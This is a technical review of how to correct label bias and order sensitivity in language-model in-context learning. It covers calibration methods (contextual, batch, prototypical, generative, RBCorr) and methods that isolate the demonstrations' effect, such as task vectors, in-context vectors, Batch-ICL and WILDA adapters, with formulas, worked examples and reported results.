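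The choice of empty input affected accuracy. In a one-shot SST-2 test, accuracy was 66.5 per cent without correction, 69.1 with "the" as the empty input, 74.2 with "N/A" and 79.3 with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs ("N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string), which gave 79.0. If all these inputs were neutral and the bias were the same for every input, the corrections would all have been the same.

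### When the neutral input isn't neutral

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a bias that testing the model with "N/A" doesn't reveal. They used a collection of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral" in nearly equal numbers. GPT-J preferred neither label when the query was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words were drawn from the tweets. They call this domain-label bias and attribute it to associations between words and labels in the model's training text. In the same way, the vocabulary of medical notes might push a model towards "sick" over "healthy", whatever a particular note says.

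Their method, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with twenty strings of random words from the task's own texts, each as long as the average text. The strings make no sense as sentences but have the right vocabulary. With D as the demonstrations, the method computes

P̄(y) = (1/20) Σⱼ P(y | random stringⱼ, D)

and picks the label with the largest P(y | x, D) / P̄(y). For the tweets, an average of 0.95 means a subtraction of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, from the margin of "hate" over "neutral". A tweet then counts as hateful only if the model gave "hate" more than 95 per cent.

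Across 24 datasets, domain-context calibration raised average macro-F1 by 20 per cent for GPT-J and 18 per cent for GPT-3. It helped most where the domain bias was strong. On three tweet datasets with eight demonstrations, GPT-J scored 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration. With no demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9, so subtracting a bad estimate of the offset can be much worse than making no correction.

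Fei and colleagues also changed one part of the calibration at a time. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped, because "N/A" is biased. On sentiment tasks, calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" left the model leaning towards "positive". Longer random strings helped further, and words from the task's own texts brought another large improvement.

Another way to avoid the domain bias is to choose label words without associations. When Fei and colleagues used "X" and "Y" for the tweets, the bias disappeared and the uncorrected scores rose. But the best result came from "hate" and "neutral" after domain-context calibration. The meaningful labels evidently carried useful information along with the bias, and subtracting the bias kept most of that information.

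Random strings and "N/A" both work poorly when the query has two parts. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are replaced with "N/A", they match exactly, and the model may treat that match as evidence that they belong together. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested both methods on the smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 with one demonstration per class. Accuracy on QNLI fell from 81.2 per cent to 56.9 with contextual calibration and to 65.6 with domain-context calibration. The random strings may have failed because chance overlaps between them also look like evidence of a match.

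### Estimating the offset from real queries

Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped looking for a neutral input. Their batch calibration takes M real queries without labels, averages the log-probability of each label over them, and subtracts the averages. For two labels this comes to

corrected m(x) = m(x) − (1/M) Σᵢ m(xᵢ)

The average margin of a batch is the offset plus the average task signal. If the batch has as many positive as negative queries, and the signals are about equally strong in both directions, the signals cancel and leave the offset.

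On QNLI batch calibration gave 82.5 per cent. The averages over 13 tasks, again with one demonstration per class, were as follows.

| Method | PaLM 2, small | PaLM 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Prototypical calibration | 67.7 | 76.1 |
| Batch calibration | 74.4 | 81.1 |

On the small model, the two methods with artificial inputs did worse on average than no correction. Batch calibration wasn't always best, and on two paraphrase tasks it lowered the large model's accuracy by about 3 points. It needed only around ten unlabelled queries for a strong result, and a user can keep a running average as more arrive. A variant scales the subtracted averages by a factor chosen on labelled data, which added 1 point on average. Guo and Yuan saw a similar gap between methods in their study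 of label collapse, where batch calibration restored balance in all 45 collapsed conditions and contextual calibration in 16.

Batch calibration goes wrong when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose an unbiased model answers ten queries, nine positive and one negative (the numbers are invented). The positive queries have margins of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 3.6, and the negative one has a margin of −3, so all ten answers are right. The mean margin is 1.5, which batch calibration subtracts from each margin. The three positive queries at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 then fall below zero, and accuracy drops from 100 to 70 per cent.

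More generally, let π be the share of positive queries in the batch, and μ₊ and μ₋ the mean margins of the two classes. The mean of the batch is

(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 + (π − ½)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The first term is the estimate a balanced batch would give, and the second is the error, which is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 in the example. The error grows with the distance between the classes, so the estimate is more distorted for a model that separates them more strongly. If a batch contains only positive reviews, about half of them fall below the mean and get the label "negative".

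A small batch from a balanced task can also be unbalanced by chance. In ten random queries, the share of positives typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points. With the same distance of 5 between the classes, this causes an error of 0.8, which does little harm if few queries lie near the cut-off.

Batch calibration also requires all the queries to share a prompt. Some systems retrieve new demonstrations for every query, so each prompt has its own offset. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that estimating a separate correction for each prompt by repeated sampling can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that ignoring the differences between prompts makes the results worse.

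### Clusters in place of an average

Prototypical calibration, the method of Han and colleagues, is older than batch calibration and copes better with unequal classes. It starts from the idea that queries of the same class get similar scores and so form a cluster. For N classes, each unlabelled query gives a vector X of N label log-probabilities. The method fits a mixture of N bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters to these vectors:

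P(X) = Σₙ αₙ · Normal(X; μₙ, Σₙ)

Here αₙ is the share of queries in cluster n, μₙ is the cluster's centre and Σₙ describes its spread. The expectation-maximization algorithm finds these values by alternating between estimating how likely each query is to belong to each cluster and refitting the clusters to those estimates.

The method matches the initially unlabelled clusters to labels to maximise the sum of the centres' log-probabilities for their assigned labels. With two labels, this gives "positive" to the cluster with the higher average margin. An offset doesn't affect the choice because it moves both clusters equally. A new query then gets the label of the cluster under which its scores are most probable. Han and colleagues leave out the shares αₙ at this step so that an unbalanced sample doesn't favour the larger class.

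If the two clusters have the same spread, the boundary on the margin lies halfway between their centres, and the method is equivalent to subtracting an offset. If the spreads differ, the boundary moves towards the tighter cluster. With enough queries like those in the example above, the boundary would lie near −0.5, halfway between the class means of 2 and −3, and all ten answers would still be right.

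Across nine datasets and several GPT models, prototypical calibration was on average 13 points more accurate than no correction and 6 points more accurate than contextual calibration. Han and colleagues also varied the share of positive examples in the unlabelled sample. Accuracy was highest when the sample was balanced, but prototypical calibration still beat contextual calibration on both tasks they tried when the sample was extremely unbalanced.

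Fitting the clusters can fail. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, prototypical calibration lowered the large PaLM 2's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 90.0 to 64.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22 points across sets of demonstrations. It also needed more than 500 unlabelled queries before its results settled. No choice of boundary helps if the scores don't separate the classes. Han and colleagues found no benefit from prototypical calibration for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

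### Queries that the model writes itself

Generative calibration needs no unlabelled data. The model continues the prompt with 100 new inputs in the style of the demonstrations, then labels each one. The average of these label probabilities estimates the label marginal p(y), the overall probability of each label under the prompt. The method then divides the model's label probabilities for a test input by this estimate.

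*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* derives this from Bayes' rule. It supposes that the model has the right idea of what positive and negative reviews look like, but the wrong idea of how common they are. If q(y) is the true share of each class, the corrected probabilities are

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

The method sets q(y) equal for all classes. If a task has nine positive queries for every negative one, this omits a term of log 9, or about 2.2, from the margin. The paper reports that two ways of estimating q(y) were both too unstable to use.

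In tests on 12 tasks and 12 models with up to 33 billion parameters, the method raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points. It beat contextual, domain-context and prototypical calibration on average, although prototypical calibration had to use the same generated inputs. On AG News with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, it reduced the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 0.25 to 0.03, while contextual calibration reduced it to 0.10.

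A weak point in the derivation is its assumption that the model's writing and its labelling come from one consistent set of probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires. In the paper's own illustration, the model sees positive demonstrations, then writes reviews such as "pretty darn good" and "unexpected and absolutely amazing" and labels them positive with near certainty. The average is 96 per cent positive. Those labels are correct, so they don't by themselves show that the model would mislabel a negative review, and they justify a large correction only if the assumption holds. A model that wrote mostly positive reviews but labelled real ones without bias would get a correction it didn't need, much as in batch calibration with an unbalanced batch.

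### Labels of several tokens

Most of these studies used one-token labels, sometimes rewriting the labels to make this possible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, studied multi-token labels such as "card delivery estimate", from Banking77, a set of 77 types of bank enquiry. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long labels are at a disadvantage.

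A common remedy is to score each label by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the nth root of their product for a label of n tokens. This can overcorrect. Suppose a three-token label has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and a one-token label has a probability of 0.2 (invented numbers). The product for the long label is 0.081, so the short label scores higher. The geometric mean for the long label is 0.43, so it scores higher than the short one, but only because its last two tokens are easy to guess from its first. "Business & Finance" benefits in this way, since "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &".

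Normalised contextual calibration takes the geometric mean and then divides it by the label's probability on empty inputs, averaged over five of them:

score(y | x) = P(y | x, D)^(1/n) / P_baseline(y)

In the invented case, suppose the long label also gets 0.43 on an empty input and the short one gets 0.05. Dividing by these values gives the long label a score of 1 and the short label a score of 4. The short label wins again because the query raised its probability. Taking the root rescales each label's log-probability according to its length, which is more than subtracting an offset. The division then subtracts an offset from each label's log-probability.

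With five demonstrations, the method raised the average macro-F1 over eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.5 to 64.5 for the 70B version. Plain contextual calibration, extended to whole labels without the root, averaged only 15.4 for the smaller model and scored 0.1 on Banking77. Short labels have a much higher probability than long ones on an empty input, so dividing by that probability penalises them heavily and most answers become long labels.

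Normalised calibration lowered performance on AG News (from 83.8 to 78.0 for the smaller model) and on SST-5, a five-level sentiment task. Both tasks have so few classes that five demonstrations can show every label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the demonstrations had already corrected the model's bias on these tasks, and that calibration therefore added a new error.

### A balanced set of labelled questions

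The most direct way to estimate the offset is to average over queries whose classes are known to be balanced. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages each answer's log-probability over about 100 labelled questions, kept separate from the test set, and subtracts these averages from the scores on every test question. It uses the labels only to balance the set. Balancing fixes π at one half in the formula for the batch mean, which removes the error from unequal classes regardless of the class proportions in the test data.

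They tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They compared three corrections on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points.

| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading, yes or no) | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
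| Arithmetic (yes or no) | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another; three answers) | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, science and technology (four options) | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences (four options) | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Because the test sets were balanced, batch calibration and RBCorr estimate nearly the same quantity, and their results are close. Contextual calibration did well on SNLI and badly on MMLU, possibly because the question "N/A" comes with no options, so the model's bias among the letters A to D on that input may be only weakly related to its bias on a real question.

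The gains depend on how biased the model was before correction. The instruction-tuned version of the same model got 86.6 per cent on bAbI without correction, and none of the three corrections raised its accuracy by more than 5.8 points on any of the ten datasets. Larger models were also usually less biased.

Bhatt and Ivanova then applied the correction from one setting in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. About 10 per cent of transfers between models succeeded, as did 10 per cent between prompt formats and 22 per cent between datasets. This agrees with the earlier finding about cut-offs, so a user has to estimate the offset again after almost any change.

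Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested contextual calibration in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*. They asked models to rate the sentiment of a review from 1 to 5, then reversed the scale in the instructions and demonstrations, so that 5 meant "very negative". Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their rating for 8.5 to 19.5 per cent of reviews, although for four of them the changes weren't clearly more frequent than between two randomised runs of the same prompt. A constant preference for particular digits would cause such changes, and subtracting it should reduce them. In tests on smaller open models, contextual calibration didn't reduce them, and neither did PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for certain answer positions by rearranging the options. The experiment doesn't show whether these methods estimated the preference badly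 or the preference wasn't constant.

### What the corrections need

| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | "N/A" and similar inputs | none | these inputs favour no label |
| Domain-context | random words from the task | about 50 unlabelled texts | random words favour no label |
| Batch | mean over real queries | 10 or more unlabelled queries | the batch is balanced |
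| Prototypical | clusters of scores | a few to over 500 unlabelled queries | each class forms one cluster |
| Generative | queries the model writes | none | its writing and labelling share one bias; true classes are balanced |
| Normalised | empty inputs, adjusted for label length | none | these inputs favour no label |
| RBCorr | mean over a balanced set | about 100 labelled questions | new questions have the same offset |

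All seven need a fixed list of answers. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) makes this its main objection, because tasks such as converting a file from one format to another have no such list. Zhao and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by calibrating the first token of a free-form answer over the whole vocabulary. This raised the largest GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy in recalling facts from 23.5 to 30.1 per cent, but the gain disappeared with four demonstrations.

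The methods also need the probabilities of the answers, which many commercial models do not provide. Some interfaces return them only for the 20 most likely tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. That is usually enough for "positive" and "negative", but not for 77 labels of several tokens each. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating the bias of a closed model by sampling many answers with high randomness, but warn that this may be less precise.

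Sampling also requires many samples per query, because the correction needs each query's margin as well as the offset, and a single answer of "positive" gives only the sign of the margin. With 100 samples per query, a probability near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the true probability of "positive" is 99 per cent, all 100 samples will be positive 37 per cent of the time, and then the user can't tell how much the margin exceeds the offset.

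## The view that examples shift the model's internal state and the shift can be isolated

Calibration corrects the answer scores after the model has computed them. Other researchers intervene earlier, trying to isolate the shift that examples cause in the model's internal state and apply it to queries without any examples. If this works, the order and choice of the examples can matter only once, when researchers extract the shift. Unlike most calibration methods, this approach also covers tasks with free-form answers, such as rewriting a rude sentence politely.

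The case for this view starts from the approximate split of an attention head's output into a zero-shot part and a part due to the demonstrations.

### How a head's output splits in two

Consider a head at some position in the query, with attention query q. The tokens it attends to fall into two groups. The hidden states of the demonstration tokens are the columns of a matrix X_d, and those of the query's own tokens are the columns of X_q. The matrices W_K and W_V turn hidden states into keys and values. Writing [X_d, X_q] for the two matrices side by side, the head's output is

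f = W_V [X_d, X_q] · softmax( (W_K [X_d, X_q])ᵀ q / √d )

Linear attention drops the softmax and the scaling by √d, so the weight on each token is just the product of its key with q:

f ≈ W_V [X_d, X_q] (W_K [X_d, X_q])ᵀ q

Now let V_d = W_V X_d and K_d = W_K X_d be the values and keys of the demonstrations, and V_q and K_q those of the query's own tokens. Then

f ≈ [V_d, V_q] [K_d, K_q]ᵀ q = (V_d K_dᵀ + V_q K_qᵀ) q

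The last step works because the matrix product is a sum with one term per token, and a sum can be split into two groups. With W_ZS = V_q K_qᵀ for the zero-shot part and ΔW_ICL = V_d K_dᵀ for the part due to in-context learning, the result is

f ≈ (W_ZS + ΔW_ICL) q

Jukić and Šnajder give these steps in full, expanding on a shorter derivation by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. The query's tokens do not appear in ΔW_ICL, so in this approximation the demonstrations act like a change to the head's weights that one could compute once and reuse for every query.

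In an invented example, the first coordinate of a key stands for praise and the second for complaint. A positive demonstration has key (1, 0) and value (0, 1), and a negative one has key (0, 1) and value (0, −1), so the second coordinate of the output is evidence for "positive". The query's text has key (1, 1) and value (1, 0). The outer product of the query's value and key is W_ZS, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The sum of the same products for the two demonstrations is ΔW_ICL, with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1).

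For a review with more praise than complaint, let q = (2, 1). The query part is W_ZS q = (3, 0), the demonstration part is ΔW_ICL q = (0, 1), and the output is (3, 1). Adding the three tokens one at a time gives the same result: 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 1·(0, −1) = (3, 1). For a review with more complaint than praise, let q = (1, 2), and the demonstration part becomes (0, −1). The same matrix pushes the first review towards "positive" and the second towards "negative", whereas a single fixed vector would push both the same way.

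### What the approximation drops

Real heads use softmax, which makes the weights add up to one. In the example, without demonstrations, the query's own text gets all the attention and the output is (1, 0). With demonstrations and q = (2, 1), leaving out √d, the weights are 0.67 on the query's text, 0.24 on the positive demonstration and 0.09 on the negative one. The output is (0.67, 0.15). The demonstrations lower the first coordinate by a third because they receive a third of the attention and their value vectors are zero in that coordinate.

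The size of this effect depends on the query. With q = (3, 0), a review of pure praise, the query's text has the same raw score as before, but the positive demonstration now matches better and the query's own share falls to 0.49. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, write the softmax version as

f = α h(query) + (1 − α) h(demonstrations)

where each h is the head's output when it attends only to that group of tokens, and α is the share of attention on the query's own tokens. Unlike the linear split, this one is exact. But α depends on both the query and the demonstrations, so there is no fixed ΔW_ICL to store.

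The derivation also covers only one part of one layer. Jukić and Šnajder point out that it leaves out the feed-forward blocks, their activation functions and the residual connections. From the second layer on, the representations of the query's tokens already contain information from the demonstrations. X_q is then no longer what the model would compute without the demonstrations, so W_ZS is strictly a zero-shot term only in the first layer.

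Nor does the split remove the effect of order, because reordering the demonstrations changes their hidden states and therefore ΔW_ICL.

### The comparison with gradient descent

The demonstration term looks like a training step. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a linear layer with weights W₀ sees training inputs xᵢ, and each produces an error signal eᵢ (with the step size included). The change in the weights is ΔW = Σ eᵢ xᵢᵀ, and for a new input x the layer computes

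(W₀ + ΔW) x = W₀ x + Σ eᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This has the form of linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Jukić and Šnajder cite 1964 work on pattern recognition for this identity. Dai and colleagues went further and argued that GPT models in effect perform gradient descent when they read demonstrations. Later papers often call the demonstration term a "meta-gradient".

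The resemblance in form is weak evidence, because any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products. For ΔW_ICL to be a real training step, the values would have to behave like errors, which in training come from comparing a prediction with the right answer. A value is only a hidden state multiplied by W_V. A model might learn weights that make its values act like errors, but the algebra doesn't show that this happens.

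Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that much of the theory likening in-context learning to gradient descent used hand-built weights unlike those of real language models, and that many of the experiments used models trained specifically to learn in context. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, they found that the two processes changed the output probabilities in different ways. The processes also differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples. In-context answers depend on that order, but a single gradient descent step on a whole batch can't, because it adds up the examples' contributions.

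Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on the similarity measures that earlier work had used as evidence of gradient descent. In ordinary training, the change to an early layer depends on the later layers, whereas a model reading a prompt computes its layers strictly from first to last. But they also found that a variant of gradient descent that follows this order resembled in-context learning more closely. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent*, argue that whether the two match depends on the starting point.

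The equivalence to training therefore remains unproven for real language models, but the methods for isolating the shift don't depend on it. They need the demonstrations' effect to be roughly additive and reusable across queries.

### Storing the shift as a vector

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) give the model some demonstrations followed by a dummy query, and copy the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer. They call this copy the task vector. They then run the real query without demonstrations and replace the last token's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. Because the task vector comes from a dummy query, it can't contain the answer to the real one. The later layers can still attend to the real query's other tokens and apply the task to them. On simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a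 word, this recovered most of the accuracy of the full prompt.

A task vector is the same for every query, whereas the effect of ΔW_ICL depends on the query. A fixed vector can still work if it only selects the task and later layers compute the answer.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the particular heads that carry the task. Their tool is causal mediation analysis, which changes one component at a time and measures the effect on the output. They start from prompts whose demonstrations have shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer show the task. Then they replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the task:

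effect of a head = p(correct answer, head replaced) − p(correct answer, head unchanged)

If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's effect is 0.15. Todd and colleagues average each head's effect over many tasks, keep the few heads with the largest effects, and add up those heads' average outputs for a given task to get its function vector. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a zero-shot run makes the model do the task, such as giving the antonym of a word. Averaging the outputs over many prompts also reduces the influence of any particular set of demonstrations or order.

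*In-context Vectors* is aimed at tasks that turn one text into another. The user supplies pairs, such as an offensive sentence x and an inoffensive paraphrase y, and the model reads x and y separately, with no template around them. For each text, Liu and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token in every layer and join these into one long vector h. The in-context vector v is the vector of length one that maximises

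(1/k) Σᵢ (v·h(yᵢ) − v·h(xᵢ))²

where k is the number of pairs. If dᵢ = h(yᵢ) − h(xᵢ) is the difference for pair i, the solution is the leading eigenvector of Σ dᵢ dᵢᵀ, roughly the direction along which the differences are largest.

Principal component analysis, the usual way to find such a direction, first subtracts the average difference. That would be a mistake here, because it removes the change that the pairs share. For example, if two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the formula gives (1, 0), the direction of their shared change. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so principal component analysis would give (0, 1), the direction in which the pairs differ. The formula doesn't determine the sign of v, because v and −v give the same squared values, so the user must choose the one that points from x towards y.

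For a new query, the method adds λ times each layer's piece of v to the hidden state of every token at that layer, then rescales the hidden state to its original length. λ controls the strength of the shift. Subtracting v reverses the task, for example by making formal text informal. Liu and colleagues also combined vectors. Adding one for safety and subtracting one for politeness produced text that was safer but rude.

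They report better results than ordinary in-context learning on detoxification, style changes and role-play. When they asked Falcon-7B to put "Have you killed Tybalt?" into Shakespeare's English, it wrote "Hast thou killed Tybalt?" with demonstrations in the prompt and "Hast thou slain Tybalt?" with the vector.

Classification is a less natural use, because y is a single label word and x may be a whole paragraph. Much of the difference between them probably has nothing to do with the task.

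### Batch-ICL

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) designed *Batch-ICL* to remove the effect of order. Their method runs the query N times, each time with a different single demonstration, and once with none. If hᵢ is the head's output in the run with demonstration i, and h₀ the output without any, the combined shift is

Δh = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h₀)

The method adds this average to the zero-shot run, and the remaining layers produce the answer. No demonstration comes before or after another, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so in this basic form the answer can't depend on the order of the demonstrations.

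The drawback is that the model never sees two demonstrations together. Suppose the examples are 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. A model that sees them separately may infer doubling from the first and tripling from the second, and it can't compare them to find that squaring fits both. GPT-3 also tended to repeat the label of the only example in a one-shot prompt. These errors may partly cancel in the average if each label has the same number of examples.

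### Whether a compact shift is enough

The vector methods assume that the model compresses what it learns from the demonstrations. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this from controlled tasks. In tasks that require chaining two facts, the model identified the hidden concept that linked the examples and then used it step by step. In tasks that depend on a hidden number, the paper reports that low-dimensional subspaces, or a few directions in the hidden states, are enough to represent the concept.

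Having the right task variables doesn't guarantee better answers, however. In *Does Learning the Right Latent Variables Necessarily Improve In-Context Learning?*, Mittal et al. (2025) built a transformer with a bottleneck that encourages it to extract the task variables from the context. The bottleneck did extract them, but on inputs unlike the training data, the model generally predicted no better than a standard transformer because its later stages made poor use of the variables. A model could likewise make poor use of a clean task vector copied into it.

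### WILDA

Jukić and Šnajder avoid the linear approximation by training the shift into the model. In the first version of their paper, they called the method STICL (self-training in-context learning). They later renamed it WILDA (Weakly-supervised In-context Learning Disentanglement via Adapters).

WILDA uses one language model in two roles. As the teacher, the model reads the demonstrations and a query, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. As the student, it reads only the query, but with an adapter switched on. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training can change while the original ones stay fixed. For Llama 3 8B it has 21 million weights, about 0.3 per cent of the model's total, spread over the attention and feed-forward blocks. Training changes the adapter so that the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In the notation of the paper, with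 a slightly simplified teacher input, the loss is

L = Σ_(x_q in D_unlab) ℓ_CE( f_teacher([X_d; x_q]), f_student(x_q) )

Here D_unlab is a set of queries without labels, usually 100 of them, and [X_d; x_q] is the prompt with the demonstrations before the query. The cross-entropy ℓ_CE compares two sets of probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v), then

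ℓ_CE = −Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v)

For a single query, this is smallest when the two agree on every token. Training goes through the 100 queries ten times, after which the student answers new queries without demonstrations in the prompt.

The main variant, WILDA-S, reshuffles the demonstrations before each of the ten passes, so the student has to match a teacher whose answers keep changing. The student minimises its total loss on a query by predicting the average of the teacher's probabilities across the orders. In the invented table of margins near the start, the negative query had a margin of +0.5 under order 1 and −1.5 under order 2, which correspond to probabilities of 62 and 18 per cent for "positive". A student that fitted both equally well would give 40 per cent and correctly answer "negative", even though the teacher was wrong under order 1. Averaging all three orders gives 48 per cent,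 so the answer is still correct, but only narrowly.

Jukić and Šnajder write the student's final hidden state as the zero-shot state plus a shift, Δh_ICL. Because the shift is defined as the difference between the two hidden states, this equation holds for any two versions of a model and is not evidence that the shift is clean. Training does separate the adapter from the query, since the adapter stays the same for every input. But the shift it produces can still vary from one query to another, as ΔW_ICL q did in the two-dimensional example.

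The training takes about as much computation as 2,100 queries with sixteen demonstrations each. A prompt with the demonstrations takes about 120 times as long to process as the query alone, so after roughly that many queries the method uses less computation overall, even counting the training.

### How the student performs

Jukić and Šnajder tested WILDA on Llama 3 8B, Phi 3 mini and Llama 2 7B, all small models released in 2023 or 2024. Seven tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and two are parts of the MMLU exam. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with sixteen demonstrations. The brackets show standard deviations over ten runs, each with new demonstrations. "WILDA-F" keeps the demonstrations in one fixed order throughout training.

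| Task | 0-shot | 16-shot | In-context vectors | Batch-ICL | WILDA-F | WILDA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 62.3 | 75.1 (6.5) | 72.9 (2.7) | 77.8 (4.7) | 83.4 (0.3) | 86.0 (0.6) |
| SST (sentiment) | 79.1 | 93.5 (2.0) | 92.2 (1.8) | 94.1 (2.2) | 95.1 (0.6) | 96.1 (1.2) |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 64.3 | 77.0 (5.5) | 74.5 (6.3) | 78.0 (6.0) | 80.3 (1.4) | 81.4 (2.2) |
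| MNLI (like RTE, three answers) | 59.9 | 68.0 (3.0) | 67.0 (4.2) | 70.9 (3.5) | 72.1 (2.5) | 73.1 (2.0) |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical) | 44.6 | 58.5 (4.0) | 57.3 (3.5) | 59.8 (3.7) | 63.7 (1.5) | 64.3 (2.2) |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 63.6 | 74.0 (2.5) | 73.4 (2.3) | 75.2 (2.2) | 76.2 (1.8) | 77.7 (1.5) |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 61.1 | 70.0 (3.0) | 69.1 (2.8) | 72.5 (2.7) | 71.9 (1.9) | 73.1 (1.8) |
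| MMLU, elementary mathematics | 31.5 | 43.5 (3.5) | 41.5 (4.3) | 36.2 (4.0) | 46.0 (2.3) | 49.5 (2.0) |
| MMLU, miscellaneous | 62.5 | 84.0 (4.0) | 67.0 (4.2) | 81.0 (2.5) | 86.0 (2.3) | 88.0 (2.2) |

Scores are accuracy, except for MRPC and QQP, which use F1, and CoLA, which uses a correlation with the right answers, times 100. WILDA-S beat the ordinary 16-shot prompt on all nine tasks, by 2.6 to 10.9 points. The paper's text gives 11.9 as the largest gain, which doesn't match its table. For Phi 3, the gains were 2.5 to 10.3 points.

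The most striking result is on RTE, where the deviation fell from 6.5 to 0.6, but RTE is an outlier. On the other eight tasks the gain averaged 4.3 points, and the deviation fell by between a third and 60 per cent. RTE's development set has only 277 questions, so a deviation of 0.6 points is less than two answers. It's surprising that the scores of ten students trained on different demonstrations were so close when their teachers' scores varied so much.

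The two MMLU rows also need caution because all but one of their scores are multiples of 0.5, as a single run on 200 questions would give. Averages over ten runs could be any multiple of 0.05, so these figures look more like single runs or medians.

In-context vectors did worse than the ordinary prompt on every task, which fits the doubts about using them for classification. Batch-ICL did better on the seven GLUE tasks and worse on both parts of MMLU.

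### Stability under reordering

A trained student has no demonstrations in its prompt, so their order can affect its answers only through training. In the first version of the paper, Jukić and Šnajder measured this effect with 50 runs that used the same sixteen demonstrations in different orders. For Llama 3, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.81 points with the ordinary prompt to 0.22 with WILDA-S on RTE, from 4.19 to 1.04 on QNLI, and from 1.62 to 0.53 on SST.

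Something other than order must have caused some of the variation in this test. Batch-ICL averages separate runs, and an in-context vector depends only on the set of pairs, so both should give the same result for every order. Yet Batch-ICL's deviations ranged from 1.42 to 3.04 points, and those of in-context vectors from 1.23 to 4.08. On QNLI, in-context vectors varied nearly as much as the ordinary prompt. One possible cause is other randomness in the set-up, since the paper describes running Batch-ICL with ten epochs of fine-tuning, which the basic method doesn't have. WILDA-S varied less than the alternatives on all nine tasks, but we can't tell from the table how much of the ordinary prompt's deviation came from order.

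### Transfer and merged adapters

An adapter trained on one dataset helped somewhat on a related one. With demonstrations from QNLI, Llama 3 scored 66.3 per cent on RTE with the ordinary prompt and 69.0 with WILDA-S. With demonstrations from RTE, it scored 69.6 and 71.3 on QNLI. Phi 3's largest gain was on QQP with demonstrations from MRPC, where its score rose from 59.4 to 64.4. These gains are modest compared with those from training on the target task. Llama 3 scored 62.3 on RTE zero-shot and 86.0 when the student was trained on RTE, so the QNLI adapter gave a little over a quarter of that improvement.

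Jukić and Šnajder also trained separate adapters on different sets of demonstrations and merged them by adding their parameters. The linear formula gives a reason to expect this to work, because ΔW_ICL is a sum over the demonstration tokens, so the shift for two sets together is the sum of their separate shifts. Real adapters match this only loosely, because each one changes a weight matrix by a product BA of two thin matrices. Adding the parameters of two adapters gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains both shifts but also the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which are not part of either set's shift.

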